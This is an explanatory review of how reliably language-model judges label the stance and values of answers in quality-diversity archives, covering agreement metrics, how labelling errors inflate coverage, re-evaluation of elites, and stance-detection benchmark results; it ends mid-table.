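# How reliably language-model judges classify the stance and values of a response

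## How a judge files answers by stance and values

Some search methods use language models to collect many good answers to one open question. To keep the collection varied, the search must identify the position or values each answer expresses. This is usually done by a judge, which is a language model prompted to label or score a text that a person or another model wrote. The judge's labels determine where each answer goes, so the number of positions that appear in the finished collection depends on how well the judge told them apart.

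Suppose the question is whether a city should expand its car-free streets, an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026). The table gives five made-up answers, with labels and quality scores a judge might return.

| Answer | Stance | Value label | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Yes. Children could walk to school without dodging traffic." | for | security | 0.7 |
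| 2. "Yes. Fewer cars would mean fewer deaths at crossings." | for | security | 0.9 |
| 3. "No. People should choose for themselves how they travel." | against | self-direction | 0.8 |
| 4. "No. My mother's carers have to park outside her door." | against | benevolence | 0.6 |
| 5. "Yes, but let disabled residents drive to their doors." | neutral | benevolence | 0.7 |

Stance is the position a text takes on a stated claim or question, here for, against or neutral. A value label names the value the text expresses or appeals to. Together they form the answer's descriptor, the measurement that determines where the answer is filed in the collection, called an archive. Three stances and three values divide the archive into nine cells, each normally with room for one answer. Answers 1 and 2 belong in the same cell, so the archive keeps only answer 2, which has the higher score and becomes that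 cell's elite. Four of the nine cells now hold an answer, so coverage is 44%. The quality-diversity (QD) score is the sum of the elites' quality scores: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 3.0.

The judge called answer 5 neutral, but many readers would call it conditional support. If the reference label is "for", then answer 5 is misfiled, meaning that the judge put it in a different cell from the one its reference label assigns.

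### The MAP-Elites loop

The usual way to fill such a grid is an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, tried out on neural networks and soft robots. The user chooses a quality measure f and the dimensions of the descriptor, and cuts each dimension into bins. The search files a first batch of random candidates and then repeats five steps:

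1. **Select.** Pick a filled cell at random and take out a copy of its elite.
2. **Vary.** Change the copy to make a new candidate, x′.
3. **Score.** Compute its quality, f(x′).
4. **File.** Compute its descriptor, which points to one cell.
5. **Replace.** If that cell is empty, or if f(x′) is higher than the score of the answer already there, store x′ and discard the old occupant. Otherwise discard x′.

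Candidates compete only with the occupant of their own cell, so the judge's filing strongly affects which ones survive. Say the search varies answer 3 into "No. Shopkeepers should decide when their deliveries come", with a quality of 0.7. If the judge files it under self-direction, it loses to answer 3 and is discarded, but if the judge files it under security, it fills an empty cell and later rounds can build on it. In their neural-network experiment, Mouret and Clune found that most elites descended from parents in nearby cells, though whole lines of descent often crossed much of the map.

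Mouret and Clune point out that an empty cell can mean either that no such solution exists or that the search failed to find it, so their definition of coverage counts only the cells that can be filled. When a judge assigns answers to cells, an empty cell can also mean that the search found such an answer but the judge gave it a different label.

That problem hardly arises with robots, because a simulator reports a robot's height and weight directly. Research in that tradition can assume a descriptor, as *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explicitly does. No instrument measures the stance of a paragraph, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used a language model instead. Its method, QDAIF, uses language models for varying, scoring and filing, and ordinary code for selection and replacement.

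One of their tests collected opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods. A 13-billion-parameter model wrote each new text by continuing a prompt that contained three existing ones. A 70-billion-parameter model, further trained to follow instructions, then judged the text twice. Under the quality prompt, it answered yes or no to whether the text was closely related to the topic, which was the only criterion for quality. Under the descriptor prompt, it classified the text's sentiment as "positive" or "negative". The probabilities it gave to these two replies determined a number between 0 and 1, which placed the text in one of 20 bins. The bins were 0.005 wide at the two ends and 0.3 wide in the middle. Each run lasted 2,000 iterations. The software kept up to 100 texts in each bin instead of the usual one, but the QD score still counted only the best.

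Those prompts limit what the archive can show. A high quality score shows only that a text is on topic. One entry that keeps repeating that its writer dislikes vegetables scored 0.953. The descriptor offers no neutral reply, so a moderate opinion can appear only as the judge's uncertainty between two words. An entry whose writer eats vegetables occasionally but prefers chicken and beef scored 0.018, which put it in the fourth bin from the negative end. That score is defensible as a measure of sentiment but rather severe as a measure of stance.

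For poems, Bradley and colleagues switched to GPT-4 and asked it to choose one of five genres and one of five tones, which gives a grid of 25 named cells, closer to the car-free example. *DéjàQ* (2026) runs MAP-Elites over categories to build practice questions for a language model. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for recommendations, a language model compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours and adds it to the archive if it seems new. The archive kept growing, but the average distance in meaning between its entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the check admits distinct ideas from areas the archive already covers. The number of answers a judge accepts as different is therefore a poor guide to how widely they range.

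### Why anyone wants such a collection

Many questions have no single correct answer, and a model that picks one leaves out the rest. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question x is its Overton window, W(x). The term comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all of W(x), either as a set of answers or as one response that brings them together.

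Current chatbots fall well short of this, according to *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,208 people in the United States wrote their own opinions, voted on one another's and rated responses from eight models, across 60 questions. People who voted alike formed a viewpoint group, and a response covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. On gun control the votes produced six viewpoints, so a response that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. The eight models' average scores ran from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covered it raised the average to 0.687. This is a fair argument for collecting several answers instead of polishing one, although the pooled responses still missed almost a third of the viewpoints.

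Asking one model repeatedly is a weak substitute, because the training that makes models helpful also narrows the range of their answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a test in which each model answered "Name a shade of blue" 100 times. The original Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different shades, and a version trained for variety gave 40.

Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn that a badly drawn window can produce false balance by presenting fringe and well-supported views as equals. Wu and Bodhwani add that a system can look more pluralistic just by generating more views, including views that nobody holds. They would report both the share of human-supported views that the system produced and the share of produced views that people support. An archive's coverage is instead the share of cells in a designer's grid that a judge counts as filled, so a full archive can still miss a viewpoint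 for which the designer made no cell.

### Two kinds of failure

Reliability is whether a judge gives the same label despite changes that should not matter, such as a second run or a different order of the options. Validity is whether the label measures the stance or value it is meant to measure. If the judge labels answer 5 ten times and returns "neutral" six times and "for" four times, it is unreliable on this text. The error is random, so averaging over more runs helps to reduce it. If the judge returns "neutral" all ten times, and does so for every answer of the form "yes, but", while people read such answers as support, the error is systematic and more runs will reproduce it.

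The wording of a judge's instructions can determine whether its ratings are valid. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) scores its models on a benchmark where a judge rates, from 1 to 5, how well a response represents a given person. The benchmark's original prompt is meant to estimate whether that person would feel that the entire response represents their view. The 2026 paper instead has the judge rate whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. A response that lays out five positions evenly could score poorly under the original prompt and well under the new one. The two prompts would measure different things even if both gave perfectly repeatable ratings.

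Researchers check a judge's label against a reference label, usually the consensus of several human annotators. For stance and values, that consensus is often weak. In the human study of QDAIF's texts, two annotators agreed on the category of about four texts in five. Poole-Dayan and colleagues noticed that people who share a viewpoint do not always agree on whether a response represents it. Some researchers conclude that a subjective text has no single correct label, so they keep every annotator's judgment instead of the majority's. Wu and Bodhwani call this approach perspectivist research. The lack of a single correct label matters for answer 5. If three annotators label it "for" and two label it "neutral", a judge that labels it "neutral" is counted as wrong even though it agrees with two of the five people. Researchers therefore need to report how often a judge agrees with people alongside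 how often those people agree with one another. Even then, Wu and Bodhwani argue, the check matters most for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge, which an average over common ones can easily hide.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of texts on which judge and reference label match. It flatters a judge when one label is common. Take 100 answers, sorted as for or against by people and by a judge:

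| | Judge: for | Judge: against |
|---|---|---|
| People: for | 72 | 8 |
| People: against | 8 | 12 |

They match on 84 answers. But a judge that stamped "for" on everything would match on 80 without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Both sides use "for" 80% of the time, so pₑ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. The observed agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The judge that always outputs "for" has a kappa of 0.

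Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea and equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also handles more than two raters, and it can take the order of labels into account, so that confusing "for" with "neutral" counts as a smaller disagreement than confusing "for" with "against". With two raters and unordered labels, it is almost the same as kappa, 0.50 in this example.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. For "against", precision is the share of the judge's "against" labels that are right, and recall is the share of truly "against" answers that the judge labeled "against". Both are 12/20 here, so the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.60. The "for" label has an F1 score of 0.90, which makes macro-F1 0.75. This average gives the rare stance as much weight as the common one, which suits an archive where a cell for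 a rare position counts as much as any other.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show in *Reliability without Validity* how much the choice of measure matters. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of their tests was MT-Bench, 2,391 comparisons in which human experts had said which of two chatbot responses was better, or called a tie. Every judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points below its raw agreement with the experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, matched the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511.

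Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They give the chance level on MT-Bench as about one third. At that level, raw agreement of 0.85 would mean a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes every comparison that the experts called a tie, while the kappa figure apparently includes them. On RewardBench, which has no ties because one response is always the preferred one, the average gap was only about 10 points.

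The same study shows that a judge can give the same verdicts on repeated runs and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest among the judges whose test-retest reliability was measured. Yet it changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs when the two responses swapped places. Norman and colleagues treat this as a failure of validity. It is equally a failure of reliability in the wider sense, since the order of two responses should not matter. Rerunning the same prompt will never reveal this failure.

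These judges were choosing the better of two responses, not labelling stance, and their reasoning was switched off or cut short, so the size of the gap does not apply to an archive of opinions. The problem with ties may well apply, because "neutral" in stance labelling is much like a tie in a comparison. A test that scores a judge only on texts that people marked "for" or "against" leaves out answers like the fifth one about car-free streets.

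## How labelling errors change an archive

A few labelling mistakes barely change a judge's accuracy, kappa or macro-F1, because these are calculated over many answers. The same mistakes can affect coverage far more, because a cell counts as filled once it holds a single answer, and one wrong label can put an answer in a cell that should be empty. A judge can therefore do very well on a labelled test set and still produce an archive whose coverage is badly wrong.

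### How one mistake fills an empty cell

Suppose the archive for the question about car-free streets now has five cells in a row: strongly against, against, neutral, for and strongly for. The search has found 300 answers that belong under "for" and no strongly worded answers on either side, so both end cells should be empty. The judge mislabels each of the 300 answers as "strongly for" with probability e.

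The judge keeps any one of these answers out of the end cell with probability 1 − e. If its mistakes on different answers are independent, it keeps out all n of them with probability (1 − e)^n. The end cell falsely fills whenever at least one answer gets through:

P(false filling) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If the judge has a 1% chance of mislabelling each of 300 answers, the chance that it makes no errors is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the end cell is wrongly filled with probability 0.951. If another 300 answers sit under "against" and the judge errs at the same rate there, the chance that both end cells are wrongly filled is 0.951 × 0.951, or about 90%. The archive then shows coverage of 5 out of 5 when the true coverage is 3 out of 5.

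This judge's accuracy is excellent by ordinary standards. If the search also found 300 neutral answers and the judge labelled them all correctly, it mislabelled about 6 of the 900 answers, an accuracy of 99.3%. But keeping the risk of false filling to 5% at each end would require an error rate of about 0.017%, or one answer in 5,800.

When e is small, the probability that the judge misplaces at least one answer into the cell depends almost entirely on e × n, the expected number of such errors. If that number is three, the probability is about 95%.

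| Error rate into the empty cell | 30 nearby answers | 100 nearby answers | 300 nearby answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Here n counts every nearby answer the search has filed, including those it discarded straight away. People run a search longer to fill more cells, but this also makes false filling more likely. The opinion runs in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* averaged 100 answers per cell. If 1% of the answers in one cell were misfiled into an empty neighbouring cell, the probability of falsely filling that neighbour would be 63%. The poetry runs had only 200 iterations for 25 cells, or 8 poems per cell, so the same assumed error rate would give a probability of about 8%.

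Labelling errors mostly raise coverage, because they make empty cells look filled more often than they make filled cells look empty. With a 5% error rate, a cell with 10 genuine answers ends up empty only if the judge mislabels all ten, a chance of about one in ten trillion. Only cells with one or two genuine answers are at real risk of being emptied.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- **The error rate is specific to the cell.** It is the rate at which nearby answers stray into this particular cell. A judge with 95% overall accuracy might almost never confuse "for" with "strongly for", or might make most of its mistakes there.
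- **Every answer carries the same risk.** In practice answers near the boundary are riskier. For a given average error rate, such differences make false filling slightly more likely.
- **Mistakes are independent.** MAP-Elites makes new answers by varying old ones, so 300 answers may really be 30 families of ten near-copies, and the judge may get a whole family right or wrong together. The effective n is then 30, and the probability drops from 95% to 26%.
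- **Any answer can fill an empty cell.** A minimum quality score would shut some of the strays out.

Independence is the assumption least likely to hold in a real search, so 95% is an overestimate for an archive full of near-copies. But even 26% is a large effect for a 1% error rate.

### Misfiled elites

Errors also do damage in cells that deserve to be filled. Suppose now that the search did find 10 strongly supportive answers, alongside the 300 ordinary ones, and that the judge's error rate is 5%. It correctly files about 9.5 of the 10 and pushes about 15 of the 300 into the same cell. If true members and intruders draw their quality scores from the same distribution, each of these 24.5 answers is equally likely to be the best. The elite is then an intruder with probability

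15 / (15 + 9.5) ≈ 61%

Coverage is correct in this case because the position does exist among the answers. But anyone who opens the cell to read the strongest case for car-free streets will probably find a moderate one. There are many more moderate answers, so the small share mislabelled into this cell can outnumber the answers that belong there, even if nearly all of those are labelled correctly.

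A misfiled elite is more likely when intruders tend to score higher than true members. If each intruder's score is distributed like the better of two draws from the true members' distribution, an intruder beats a true member two times in three. Each intruder is then twice as likely to win as each true member, and the probability of a misfiled elite is 30 / (30 + 9.5), or 76%. If true members have the same advantage instead, the probability falls to 7.5 / (7.5 + 9.5), or 44%. Which group has the advantage depends partly on whether the judge's quality scores favour some stances over others.

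*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from robotics. A faulty sensor reports that a robot is walking on three legs when it is using all four. The robot is faster than any that really walks on three legs, so it replaces them in their cell and the final collection has no three-legged walkers. An opinion archive could lose its minority positions the same way if polished moderate answers were misplaced in cells meant for blunter ones.

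Both kinds of error also inflate the QD score. Suppose every elite in the first example scores 0.9. The three genuine cells add up to 2.7, but the archive's QD score is 4.5. A mislabelled response in a genuine cell can only raise that cell's score, because it replaces the occupant only if it scores higher.

Labelling errors also affect later rounds of the search, because elites become parents. Once both end cells in the first example have filled, 40% of all parents come from cells that should be empty. The search then produces more variations on moderate opinions while appearing to explore strong ones. If the judge's mistake was random, it will place most of the offspring back in the moderate cells. If the mistake came from a phrase that the judge regularly misreads, offspring that keep the phrase will also land in the end cell, and later rounds will select the best of them.

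In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) measured how many elites end up in the wrong cell when evaluations are noisy. They added random noise to quality and descriptor in three tasks: a mathematical test function, a robot arm and a six-legged robot. Each archive had about 10,000 cells. When they evaluated the elites 50 more times, fewer than 20% belonged in the cells where ordinary MAP-Elites had put them. The figure is this low largely because the grid was so fine. On a square grid whose axes run from 0 to 1, their descriptor noise is about as wide as a cell, so many solutions would have missed their cell even without any selection. Stance archives usually have a few wide cells, so their share of misfiled elites could be much lower.

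Better quality scores do not correct filing errors. In the same experiment, one method re-evaluated elites when new solutions challenged them but never moved an elite to another cell. It did even worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. Its misfiled elites were good solutions, so the extra measurements confirmed their scores and made them harder to replace.

### Scores and labels as distributions

The survey *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) had already described noisy evaluation as one of the main challenges for this family of algorithms. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, gave the problem a general form. In ordinary MAP-Elites, each solution i has one quality score, or fitness, fᵢ and one descriptor dᵢ. The aim is to find the archive A that maximises the QD score:

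maximise Σ fᵢ over all i in A, with every dᵢ in cellᵢ

In an uncertain domain, evaluating the same solution again can give different values. Flageat and Cully therefore treat fitness and descriptor as distributions, from which each evaluation takes one draw. The revised objective uses the expected values, written E:

maximise Σ E[fᵢ] over all i in A, with every E[dᵢ] in cellᵢ

Under the revised objective, a solution belongs in the cell that contains its average descriptor, even if a single evaluation places it in another cell. If neither value varies between evaluations, the revised objective is the same as the original.

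Repeated judgements are easy to average when the judge gives stance as a number. Labels such as "security" and "benevolence" have no average, so the nearest equivalent is the label the judge gives most often. Averaging can go wrong even for ordered labels. If a judge reads a sarcastic answer as "strongly for" half the time and "strongly against" the other half, the average is neutral, a label it never gave. Flageat and Cully acknowledge this weakness in their method, which averages each dimension of the descriptor separately and can produce a description unlike anything the solution does.

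Flageat and colleagues call a solution lucky if an unrepresentative evaluation made it look better or more novel than it is. MAP-Elites collects such solutions because it keeps the highest-scoring solution in each cell and never re-evaluates it. If 300 answers land in one cell, all with a true quality of 0.70, and the judge's scores vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.05, the elite's recorded score will average about 0.84, and all of the excess is luck. A new answer then needs even more luck to replace it. They describe how this can escalate until the scores in an archive are quite unrealistic.

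Varying existing elites adds to the problem, since the search keeps evaluating similar solutions until one of them gets a lucky result. In the robot tests in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, MAP-Elites overestimated its archives more than any other method. On three of the four tasks, even a version that tried random solutions instead of varying its elites gave significantly more accurate estimates. MAP-Elites also favours solutions whose descriptors vary widely, because they have a chance to survive in several cells. An ambiguous answer to the car-free question would have a similar advantage over a clear one if the judge placed near-copies of it in different cells.

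Searches that use language models also produce lucky winners. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) used an evolutionary search to design teams of small models that write code, and scored each design only once. Scores on the main configurations fell by 5–7% when averaged over five repeat evaluations, and the design that did best on re-evaluation did not come from the run with the highest score during the search. These scores came from programming problems, where success is much easier to check than stance, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about opinion archives. For text archives, *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) adopts ideas from the uncertain framework and re-evaluates elites periodically. Resampling and voting among judges both aim to prevent errors, whereas the next procedure only measures them.

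### The corrected archive

Since the recorded scores and descriptors may be lucky, they are a poor basis for judging the search. Researchers instead rebuild the archive from fresh evaluations. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call the archive that the search returns "illusory" and the rebuilt one "corrected". In the version used by Flageat and Cully, the procedure has four steps:

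1. Evaluate every elite in the returned archive another 512 times.
2. Take the median of its fitness scores and the median of each dimension of its descriptor.
3. File the elites in an empty archive according to these medians. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
4. Compute coverage and the QD score from this new archive.

Earlier studies had averaged 50 evaluations. To choose a better number, Flageat and Cully evaluated elites up to 16,384 times, treated the result as the truth and checked how close smaller samples came. The error barely fell beyond 512 evaluations. The median and the mean performed about equally well.

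They also define the QD-score loss, which is the difference between the reported and corrected QD scores, divided by the reported score. Suppose random error filled both end cells in the five-cell example. Judging the responses again would move the two misplaced ones back to the moderate cells, where each would compete with the elite already there. Coverage would fall from 5 to 3, the QD score would fall from 4.5 to about 2.7, and the loss would be 0.4. The check would take 5 × 512, or 2,560, calls to the judge. A full archive of 1,024 cells, a common size in robotics, would need more than half a million calls.

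Even a corrected archive can contain unstable solutions. Grillotti and colleagues estimated the probability that a solution, evaluated once more, would land in the cell that matches its average descriptor. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary MAP-Elites had a corrected QD score of about 118. Each solution adds at most 1 to that score, so the archive held at least that many solutions. Their probabilities of landing in the right cell added up to only 13.4, an average of at most about 11%. At that rate, a reader who judged an elite in an opinion archive again would usually get a different label from the one it is filed under.

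Correction also comes too late for some answers. In the end cell with 10 true members, an intruder probably became the elite. Re-evaluation would move the intruder to its correct cell and leave the end cell empty, because MAP-Elites had already discarded the true members. The corrected archive would then contain no strong support for car-free streets, even though the search had found ten examples. It fairly represents the answers the search kept, but it can understate the range of answers the search produced. With a complete log of the generated texts, researchers could tell whether the search never produced such answers or produced and then discarded them.

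### Errors that repetition cannot expose

For a robot, hundreds of fresh trials come close to the truth, because its typical behaviour is exactly what the descriptor is supposed to measure. Hundreds of fresh judgments of a text show only how the judge typically labels it. Suppose the judge places text x on a numerical stance scale. The score from its k-th run can be written as

sₖ(x) = t(x) + b(x) + εₖ(x)

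where t is the true stance, b is the judge's systematic error on this text and εₖ is a random error that averages zero. If the random errors are independent, averaging over M runs divides their standard deviation by √M. With 512 runs it falls to about 1/23 of its original size. The systematic error b stays exactly as it was. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) makes the same point about judges in general, adding that the bias is hard to estimate without correct labels to compare against.

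When the labels are categories, repeating the judgement can make a wrong label look more certain. The judge called the "yes, but" answer about disabled residents neutral on six runs in ten and "for" on the rest. If people read that answer as support, a single run gets it right four times in ten. The most common label over 512 runs will almost certainly be "neutral", so the corrected archive will mislabel the answer nearly every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also warns that a judge's preference for whichever response comes first can distort a majority verdict over many trials.

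In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese essays at least three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One or two calls per essay were enough for a highly repeatable score, but the judges' average severity differed by up to 219 points, and repeating the calls did not reduce the difference. Severity in marking is different from stance, but a judge that consistently places answers too far along a stance scale would shift an archive's contents in much the same way.

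Labelling errors are hardest to see when a judge runs at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its next word, and at zero the model is supposed to always pick the most probable one. Earlier test-retest studies, cited by Norman and colleagues, found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. *Feedback Over Form* recommends either averaging several runs or using temperature zero, to keep candidates that scored well by chance out of a search. For a stance judge, temperature zero would make the label more consistent between runs but no more accurate.

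If the judge is perfectly repeatable, every distribution in the uncertain framework shrinks to a single value, so the corrected archive is identical to the original and the QD-score loss is zero. In the five-cell example, a judge that misreads 1% of moderate answers and repeats each mistake on re-evaluation would still fill both end cells about 90% of the time, because the false-filling formula requires mistakes to be independent between different answers, not between repeated evaluations of the same answer. All 512 re-evaluations would repeat the wrong label, and coverage would still be 5 out of 5.

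Judges often give inconsistent verdicts even at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges on three benchmarks, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero. The variation in verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reached about 40% on close calls. The study concerned verdicts in model rankings, and all the judges ran on one cloud platform, so a stance judge could behave differently. Still, answers near the border between two cells are also close calls, and they are the most likely to end up in the wrong cell. Re-evaluation can catch some of these errors, but finding the mistakes a judge makes every time requires labels from another source, usually people.

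## Stance classification tested on human-labelled datasets

Researchers who study public opinion have labelled the stance of tweets and news articles by hand for years, and they now use those labels to test language models. In tests from 2026, the best systems match the human label for three quarters to nine tenths of the texts. Where researchers break down the mistakes, most involve the neutral label.

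### How a benchmark is built

Each item in a stance-detection benchmark consists of a text, a target and a label. The target is what the stance is about, such as a person, a policy or a claim, and the label gives the text's position on it. The same text can need different labels for different targets. For example, the answer about the carers who have to park outside a door is against car-free streets but would count as support for more parking permits.

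*StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on Arabic tweets. The test set has 996 tweets about three targets: women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. Three annotators labelled each tweet "favor", "against" or "none", and an adjudication step settled the final label. "None" covers tweets without a clear stance and tweets unrelated to the target. The official training tweets were about other subjects, so the test targets were new to the teams' systems.

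Scores on such benchmarks are usually macro-F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. The score depends heavily on which classes are averaged. StanceEval ranks teams by the average over "favor" and "against" alone, a convention that goes back to SemEval-2016, a well-known set of English tweets. Neutral tweets mislabelled "favor" still lower the precision for "favor", but only slightly when few tweets are neutral.

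The winning system on women driving had an average F1 of 89.9 on the two classes other than "none" but only 66.5 on all three, so its F1 for "none" must have been about 20 (3 × 66.5 − 2 × 89.9). Only 34 of the 352 tweets on that target were neutral, so this low score barely affected the ranking. On the other two targets, the winner scored 94.0 on two classes and 87.9 on all three, which implies about 76 for "none". The three-class score is the relevant one for an archive with a neutral cell.

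### Scores of prompted models

The top StanceEval entries were more elaborate than a single prompted judge. The team that won on the women driving target had six language models vote. It also adjusted its labels after inferring from leaderboard scores that its main error was assigning a stance to neutral tweets. People who run a search have no leaderboard to learn from, so zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no examples, is closer to how they use a judge. The best zero-shot model the organisers tried was a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024. It scored 54 on women driving and 61 on the other targets when all three classes counted.

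More recent models do better. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, September 2026) tested several on VAST, a set of English texts on many targets. GPT-5.6 scored 78.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.5, both zero-shot and with reasoning switched off. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 79.9 after training on VAST's labelled examples. On Chinese conversations about unfamiliar targets, GPT-5.6 did better than the trained model, scoring 73.6 to its 60.9.

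The way of prompting matters about as much as the model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods for LLM-based Stance Detection*, ran five methods on 15 models and 14 test sets:

| Method | Calls per text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the label directly | 1 | 61.7 |
| Add automatically generated examples of reasoning | 2 or more | 73.7 |
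| Add one example of reasoning that a person has checked | 1 | 73.6 |
| Experts and advocates debate, then a judge decides | 7 | 68.9 |
| Score and combine four lines of reasoning | 12 or more | 62.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash with one checked example had the highest average of any model, 83.3. On every model with complete results, the best of the first three methods beat the better of the last two, by 6.5 points on average. A search that calls its judge thousands of times therefore gains nothing from using a debate. These averages are somewhat inflated because only five of the 14 test sets count the neutral class in their scores, and three others have no neutral label.

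*Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, June 2026) compared four mid-sized open models on tweets. The table gives each model's macro-F1 on the 859 SemEval-2016 tweets whose author details the team could still retrieve.

| Model | Zero-shot | Ten examples | Chain of thought | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral3-14B | 50.1 | 65.4 | 34.2 | 40.4 |
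| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.5 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 64.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 72.5 | 70.5 | 23.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.6 | 74.0 | 21.2 | 62.3 |

Ten labelled examples raised Ministral's score from about 50 to 65. Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step, lowered the scores of all four models, and Ministral's fell to 34. This seems to contradict the gains that Dai and colleagues got from examples of reasoning.

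The output format is a likely cause. Beck and colleagues placed the instruction to think step by step after the slot for the label, and their software accepted only a label as output, so the models may have had little room to reason before they answered. A judge that labelled every tweet "against" would score about 21, the same as Qwen. The column is weak evidence against reasoning, but it shows that a small choice of format can badly lower a judge's score. Beck and colleagues did not look for the best prompt for each model, so better wording might raise all of these scores.

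### A second pass drifts towards neutral

The last column of the table shows the results after a common safeguard, in which the same model received the tweet, the target and its own first label, checked whether the label fitted, and replaced it if it did not.

The results depended on how many texts were neutral. On a set of German tweets about Covid-19 measures, 80% of them neutral, the second pass corrected 25.5% of the labels and introduced errors in 8.0%. On SemEval-2016, where about 27% of the texts are neutral, it corrected 11.3% and introduced errors in 22.6%. In the German set, F1 rose by 16 points for neutral tweets and fell for both positive and negative ones. Beck and colleagues conclude that the second pass mainly moved labels from a stance to neutral, which helps only when most texts are neutral. Their evidence is indirect, since they report F1 for each class and not how many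 labels moved in each direction. The models also differed widely, with Gemma introducing errors in 45% of the SemEval labels.

In an archive, this drift would move answers out of the "for" and "against" cells and into the neutral one. A search is meant to fill every cell, so its texts should be more like the balanced English set, where the second pass made results worse.

A second model may be more useful for deciding which labels a person should check. In *B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026), one model chooses a label, and a second rates the evidence for every possible label from 0 to 3 without seeing that choice. The risk score is the highest rating among the rejected labels minus the rating of the chosen one. A randomly picked wrong label had a higher risk score than a randomly picked right one 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the second model could see the first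 model's label, the figure fell to 71.0%. Reviewing the riskiest fifth of the labels would catch 41% of the errors. The first model's own confidence reached 71.9%, so the second model adds only a little.

### Models compared with human coders

The claim that language models label text better than crowd workers goes back to *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The study gave GPT-3.5 and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same instructions that trained research assistants had used to label tweets and news articles. GPT-3.5 matched the assistants about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. That figure is an average over several tasks, only one of which was labelling stance on a US internet law.

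The comparison also left out the hardest texts, because it counted only those that two assistants agreed on. The team's attempt to have people label stance in news articles failed. Two runs of GPT-3.5 agreed with each other 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained assistants, but this measures repeatability, not accuracy.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reviews later tests and reports mixed results. In one study, GPT-4 beat both experts and crowd workers on political tweets. Other comparisons, including *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2023), found that people did better in some settings and that newer commercial models were closing the gap in others. In Haman's own test, cheap models agreed 97% to 99% of the time with labels that three stronger models had assigned unanimously. The 1,000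 posts were synthetic and clear-cut, so the result is little evidence of how well models agree with people on difficult texts.

In *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, Puschmann and Meyer (2026) tested five classifiers on harder material, comparing their labels for German news with 36,320 human coding decisions. Most of those decisions were about whether an article was political or which issue it covered. For the stance test, five coders labelled each of 264 paragraphs about climate protests, a speed limit and heat pumps, giving 1,320 decisions, less than 4% of the total.

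| Classifier | Political or not (F1) | Climate stance (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 89 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 74 |
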